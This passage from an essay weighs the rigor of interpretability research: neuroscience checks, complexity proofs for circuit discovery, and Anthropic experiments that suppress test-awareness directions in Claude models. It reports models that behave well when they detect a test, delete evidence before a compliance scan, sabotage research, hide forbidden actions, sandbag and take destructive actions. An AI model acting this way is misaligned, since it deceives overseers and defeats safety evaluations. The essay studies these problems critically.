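One could object that neuroscientists reason so indirectly only because they have poor access to the brain. Another essay in The Transmitter suggests that recording and stimulating enough of a human brain with light may be physically impossible. A researcher who can read and overwrite every activation in an AI model might not need the precautions that neuroscientists developed.

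But several of the errors in this field occurred even though researchers had perfect access to the networks. There was no measurement noise in the randomized copies of BERT that seemed to represent sentiment, or in the networks where patching worked through a dormant pathway. More generally, Ramaswamy (2019) proves in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* that an experimenter who knows an animal's complete wiring and can record or silence any set of its neurons may still need an infeasible number of experiments to find out which neurons produce a behaviour.

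The premise holds for errors of reasoning, such as inferring that a system uses information because it contains it. It is much weaker for errors caused by noisy or partial recordings, which many of neuroscience's statistical methods address.

### Gershman's objection

Gershman doubts that neuroscience has much to offer AI research. He argues that its tools do not easily explain complex systems, and most of his evidence comes from artificial networks. Researchers using interventions have attributed functions to the wrong parts of a network, edits have worked outside the part that tracing had identified, and simplified descriptions have failed on new data. He adds that neuroscientists have known for nearly a decade that their tools can fail on even modestly complex circuits, and that they keep using them largely because they have nothing better. If he is right, interpretability researchers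 are adopting methods that have not worked on brains either.

A defender of the transfer can reply by distinguishing tools, such as lesions, tuning curves and dimensionality reduction, from checks, such as testing a description on unfamiliar data, comparing a patched direction with the whole layer, and shining light on animals that lack the opsin. Gershman's examples count against conclusions drawn directly from the tools, and researchers discovered most of those failures by applying a check.

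This reply works only if people use the checks, and here Gershman has a point. Many brain-imaging researchers, for example, skipped the standard corrections for multiple tests. Vilas and colleagues concede that many neuroscience studies still use the word "mechanism" for any causal link between a brain area and a behaviour. Neuroscience has found ways to expose its errors, but that doesn't mean it reliably avoids them. Gershman still thinks the exchange between the fields has been very valuable, if only because it reveals the limits of their tools and assumptions.

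### Do the checks work on networks?

Some methods from neuroscience clearly make the research more rigorous. The comparison with randomized networks, inspired by the dead salmon fMRI study, controls false positives and has cast doubt on an apparently strong result about sentiment in BERT.

Neuroscience's share of the credit is harder to determine. Permutation tests, held-out data and corrections for multiple tests belong to statistics, and AI researchers could have learned them elsewhere. Hewitt and Liang devised control tasks while working on language processing. Such checks make research more rigorous wherever they came from, but their origin matters to the claim about transfer, which is that AI research would be less rigorous without neuroscience.

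The better argument for neuroscience is that statistics textbooks do not cover most of what goes wrong when someone intervenes on a complicated system. A researcher who had read neuroscientists' work on off-target effects and on interventions that act through unintended routes would have known what to look for in language models. But this argument rests on examples, and the size of the benefit is a guess without a direct test. Such a test would repeat the experiments behind a large set of published interpretability claims to find out whether the claims that had passed checks for these problems held up more often.

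### The cost of finding a circuit

The premise about larger systems faces a mathematical objection. Suppose a researcher wants the smallest set of parts that can produce a behaviour when everything else is silent. Each part is either in the set or out of it, so $n$ parts make

$$2 \times 2 \times \dots \times 2 = 2^n$$

possible sets. Three parts make 8 sets and twenty make about a million. The roughly 300 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* make about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe.

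Testing the parts one at a time takes far less work, but it can give the wrong answer. Suppose the correct output is 1, the sum of contributions from three units: 5 from A, −5 from B and 1 from C.

| Units left in place | Output |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 |
| B and C | −4 |
| A and C | 6 |
| A and B | 0 |
| C only | 1 |

Suppose unit C in a network produces the right output alone, while units A and B only cancel each other. Removing any one of the three spoils the output, so all three look necessary. A researcher would discover that A and B are unnecessary only by removing them together.

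Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, asked whether a cleverer method could always avoid the exhaustive search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of units like those in a transformer's feed-forward parts, and proved that finding the circuit is NP-hard for many versions of the problem. This means that a method guaranteed to solve every case in time that grows only as a power of $n$, such as $n^2$ or $n^3$, would also solve hundreds of famous problems for which nobody has found such a method. Most mathematicians believe that none exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP.

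Ramaswamy and Gershman both describe the required number of experiments as exponential. However, P ≠ NP rules out only methods whose running time grows as a power of $n$. Ruling out all methods with slower than exponential growth requires a stronger conjecture. The difference matters little in practice, since many running times between the two are also impractical for a large model.

The problem stays hard even if the network has only a few layers. It gets harder if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input rather than just one. Running a proposed circuit is enough to check it on a single input, but checking it on every input may be infeasible, because a network with 100 on-off input units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful on the test data but fail elsewhere.

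#### Approximate answers

A researcher might happily settle for a circuit that is nearly the smallest. Adolfi and his co-authors considered five kinds of approximation:

- The circuit exceeds the minimum by at most a fixed number of units.
- The circuit comes as close to the minimum as the researcher likes, in percentage terms, in return for more computing time.
- The method is always fast, and wrong for only a small number of networks and inputs.
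- The method is always fast, and right with high probability.
- The method is always right, and fast with high probability.

They proved that, assuming the usual conjectures, none of the five is available in general for the main problems, which include finding small circuits, ablating units and patching them. Being unable to get arbitrarily close to the minimum does not by itself rule out a method that always stays within, say, ten times the minimum.

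Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved a stronger result for circuits with loops. Even a guarantee that loosens in proportion to the logarithm of the circuit's size is infeasible in the worst case. It is hard even to work out whether the output neuron in such a circuit will ever fire. This result applies to brains, which are full of loops, but not to a single pass through a transformer, which has no loops and which a computer can simply run.

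#### What the proofs leave open

These worst-case results show that every fast method fails on some networks, but not that those include trained networks. Programs can often solve large practical cases of satisfiability, the standard example of an NP-complete problem, which is to decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once. Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a small circuit for a single input can be translated into satisfiability, so researchers could try those programs on it. They also accept that trained networks might have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, though they think the evidence so far is against it.

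The proofs by Adolfi and his co-authors also leave out the approximation that interpretability researchers use most. Researchers usually accept a circuit if it reproduces most of the network's behaviour, for example 90% of its preference for the right name. The proofs mostly require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly, and the paper lists approximate outputs as a topic for future work.

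Some useful problems are easy, such as finding a working circuit and at least one unit whose removal breaks it. A researcher can silence units one after another, without restoring any, until the behaviour fails. The last working set is the circuit, and the unit that broke it is the breaking point. With 1,000 units, this takes at most 1,000 tests. The result depends heavily on the order of removal, because if an essential unit comes first, the "circuit" is the entire network. Adolfi and colleagues believe that a popular automated method from 2023, which removes a component whenever doing so has little effect, succeeds mainly at finding circuits of this weaker kind. That would explain why its results vary so much with the task and settings.

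Researchers can also test whether a small group of suspected backup components can replace one another on a given input. Ten such components have 1,024 combinations to test, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

Newer methods work within these limits in different ways. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the connections statistically, using computation that grows roughly with the square of the number of places examined. This is consistent with the proofs because the method is not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit for every network. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead looks for circuits with provable guarantees. Neither approach guarantees that the circuit is the only explanation, and *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) describes this ambiguity as perhaps the greatest challenge in circuit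 discovery.

The complexity results are therefore a much bigger obstacle to ruling out rival circuits than to the other three marks of rigor. Nobody can expect to rule out every rival circuit in a large network. But comparing a model of any size with 20 randomized copies takes only about 20 times as much computation as one analysis, and testing an effect on new prompts takes about as much as measuring it the first time.

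### Should researchers aim for full understanding?

If a complete account is out of reach, researchers have to decide what to aim for instead, and they debated this publicly in 2025. In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which set the field the ambitious target of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. In May, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott called the bottom-up approach a misguided quest. They argued that a large model is too complex to compress into an account a person could grasp, and that years of effort had produced little of practical use. They recommended studying high-level patterns of activity instead.

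Neel Nanda took a position between these in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, published the same month. He argued that internal methods make too many errors and can't rule out having missed something, so they should be one safeguard among several. In December his team at Google DeepMind announced that it was moving away from complete reverse engineering towards problems on which it could measure progress. Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the goal of complete reverse engineering that month in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He and his colleagues had recently trained small language models in which nearly all the weights are zero. The circuits in these models are small enough that researchers can remove everything else and check whether the behaviour remains.

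Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is convincing against a complete account of a large model, but less so against an account of one behaviour, which can leave out most of the model. Researchers could rebuild the curve detectors by hand, for example, without understanding the rest of the network. Gao's models don't resolve the worry about scale, because a circuit in a network designed for clarity may not resemble the one that does the same task in an ordinary network.

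Each aim has its own weakness in rigor. A practical tool has to beat simpler tools on a measurable task, and that requirement exposed the limits of sparse autoencoders in 2025. But a detector can pass that test by picking up a superficial cue, so its success doesn't explain anything. A claimed explanation makes more predictions that could turn out wrong, but researchers can refine it for years without anyone asking whether it helps.

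Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved towards practical work too. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on fully understanding a model's mechanisms, but over the past year has shifted to research likely to affect safety within about 18 months. One reason he gives is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, so its transcripts are less informative. Another reason is that Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what led to those decisions.

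### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Developers now examine the internals of new models to help judge whether the models are safe to release. Much of this work concerns the risk that a model behaves well in an ordinary safety test because it has detected the test, and then behaves differently in real use.

In 2025 Anthropic's researchers tried to measure this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They looked for directions in the model's activations that distinguish tests from ordinary conversations, and for sparse autoencoder features with a related meaning, including one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Then they suppressed these directions one at a time and gave the model scenarios in which it could misbehave. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, which describes the model and its safety tests, contains the results.

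In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been leaking the company's techniques to students. It learns that a compliance scan is coming and that it could delete the evidence unnoticed. The unaltered model refused to delete the files and did not mention that the situation might be a test. With one direction suppressed, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files.

Other scenarios gave weaker results.

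| Scenarios | Unaltered model | With test-related directions suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotaging research (50 prompts) | Mentioned a test in 100% of runs, never misbehaved | Mentioned it less, misbehaved in a few percent of runs |
| Financial crime | Mentioned a test in 10% of runs, never misbehaved | Mentioned it less in some cases, never misbehaved |

"A few percent" of 50 runs is one run or a few. Suppose three of 50 runs went wrong after suppression and none of 50 without it. If suppression made no difference, all three failures would fall among the suppressed runs about 12% of the time. Zero failures in 50 runs could also occur with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. These two experiments are too small to establish or rule out a modest effect. By comparison, the rise in blackmail attempts that Gurnee and colleagues measured would happen by chance about once in 10,000 times.

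The researchers also suppressed the directions during automated audits, in which another AI model plays out a scenario and scores the behaviour. For several directions, suppression made the model mention tests less and misbehave more. With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, the model trained a system on private data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy. The model mostly went along with harmful instructions rather than pursuing harmful goals of its own.

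#### Which rival explanations the controls excluded

Several things other than a representation of being tested could explain these changes.

| Rival explanation | Evidence from Anthropic | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Any disturbance of this size has the effect | In the audits, the strongest effects clearly exceeded those of random features at the same strength | More runs, on other scenarios |
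| Suppression damages the model's reasoning | Anthropic raises this possibility for the deleted files | Ordinary reasoning tasks with the same directions suppressed |
| The directions also carry information about ethics | Anthropic thinks this unlikely from their apparent meaning, but cannot rule it out | Removing any overlap with directions for ethical behaviour and repeating the experiment |
| The directions matter only under artificial suppression | Their natural activity weakly predicts misbehaviour | A stronger prediction on new scenarios |

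Using random features is like shining light on animals without the opsin. It controls for the size of the disturbance but not for its meaning, because most random features are unrelated to the scenario. Selecting the directions with the strongest effects also risks circular analysis, so researchers need to measure the effect sizes again on new prompts before relying on them.

To test whether the features' natural activity predicts misbehavior, the researchers ran an earlier version of the model ten times on each of 100 scenarios, without suppressing anything. Among the runs in which the model did not mention a test, the features' activity predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. Anthropic stresses that the features explain only a small part of the variation. The check is still valuable because very few steering studies test whether a direction matters when the model isn't being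 steered.

Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on recognising tests. Even under the most effective suppression of this recognition, the final version misbehaved less than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the suppression, and in some cases misbehaved more than Sonnet 4. The researchers do not know the mechanism, but they note that it need not be strategic, because a scenario that looks like a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles.

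### Replication in later models

A similar experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 had a smaller effect. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppression modestly increased cooperation with harmful instructions and had limited effects on other evaluations. As a rival explanation, Anthropic suggests that asking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would do the same with real users, and the test results would be a fair guide to how it behaves with them. Mowshowitz says this should not be hard to test. One way would be to check whether the same directions become active when real users make harmful requests.

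He also reports that steering made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often but did not reliably reduce its unspoken awareness of them. Experimental psychologists would call this a failed manipulation check. If an intervention removes the words but leaves the representation in place, researchers can learn little from unchanged behaviour about what the representation does.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, intervened on the written reasoning of OpenAI's models instead. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, covert misbehaviour rose when the researchers removed statements about being tested and fell when they added such statements. This is the best evidence so far that the link is general, because the models, the laboratory and the method were all different. It replicates the effect of test recognition on behaviour,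 but not any claim about particular directions inside Claude.

### Reading activations as text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic present a method for describing activations in ordinary language. They train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation $h$ into a written description, and the other turns the description back into an activation $\hat{h}$. Training rewards the pair for making $\hat{h}$ close to $h$, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

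The team used this method before releasing Opus 4.6. In a blackmail scenario like the one in the J-space study, the model refused on ethical grounds and did not mention a test. The descriptions of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". The Decoder reports that in ten of 16 evaluations, the descriptions indicated that the model recognized a test in more than 5% of cases, and that in most evaluations the model said so itself in close to 0% of cases.

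The training does not require the descriptions to be true. The copy that writes them is itself a language model, and it might add a plausible suspicion to any dramatic scenario. The rates are therefore hard to interpret without the false-positive rate, which is how often the method reports recognition of a test in ordinary conversations or in equally dramatic real ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with independent methods, which supports the descriptions better than their fluency does. They also tested the method on a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. AI agents that could read the descriptions investigated this model more successfully than agents with other tools, and could succeed without seeing its training data. AuditBench had reported less favourable results for internal tools, so the results depend heavily on which tool and benchmark researchers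 choose.

### From experiments to routine monitoring

By 2026 Anthropic was also using methods that examine a model's internals during training. *Alignment Assessment (Part 2)*, a summary of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from training and monitored sparse autoencoder features for signs of deception, awareness of being tested, and attempts to exploit the scoring.

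In June, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card stated that a closely related model, Mythos 5, sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that internal analyses indicate it "is aware that these actions are transgressive". The claim about awareness could be a reverse inference. A feature for wrongdoing might become active because the model is doing something it represents as forbidden, or because its input contains a warning. Giving the model the same warning with explicit permission to act would help to distinguish these explanations.

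Models now recognize tests more often, or at least say so more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. *Claude Opus 4.8 the system card*, another commentary, notes that Opus 4.8 seemed to mention tests more often than recent models, while data from an automated auditing tool suggested the opposite. It adds that Anthropic was confident the tool was wrong. Anthropic may have had good reasons, but a rule for resolving such conflicts is more convincing if researchers set it before they see the results.

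These measurements inform decisions about risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across its models is very unlikely, based partly on assessments of the models' behaviour and internals. The report acknowledges as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. If they do, good behaviour in the tests is weaker evidence, and the argument depends more on internal methods whose error rates are uncertain.

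Outside checks have been limited. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and other groups published an exercise in which one team trained some models to underperform on purpose, and a second team could not reliably identify them, even with access to the models' internals. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic underestimates how often the model recognises tests. It also points out that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. The critique argues that some verdicts are more confident than the methods warrant, but doesn't claim that the model is unsafe.

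Replication is the hardest of the four standards to meet for these models. Outside researchers cannot repeat an experiment on Claude's activations without access to its weights. They can try the methods on open models, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released code, along with trained autoencoders for several of those models. Anyone can now measure how often the descriptions are wrong for those models, but the error rate for Claude may differ.
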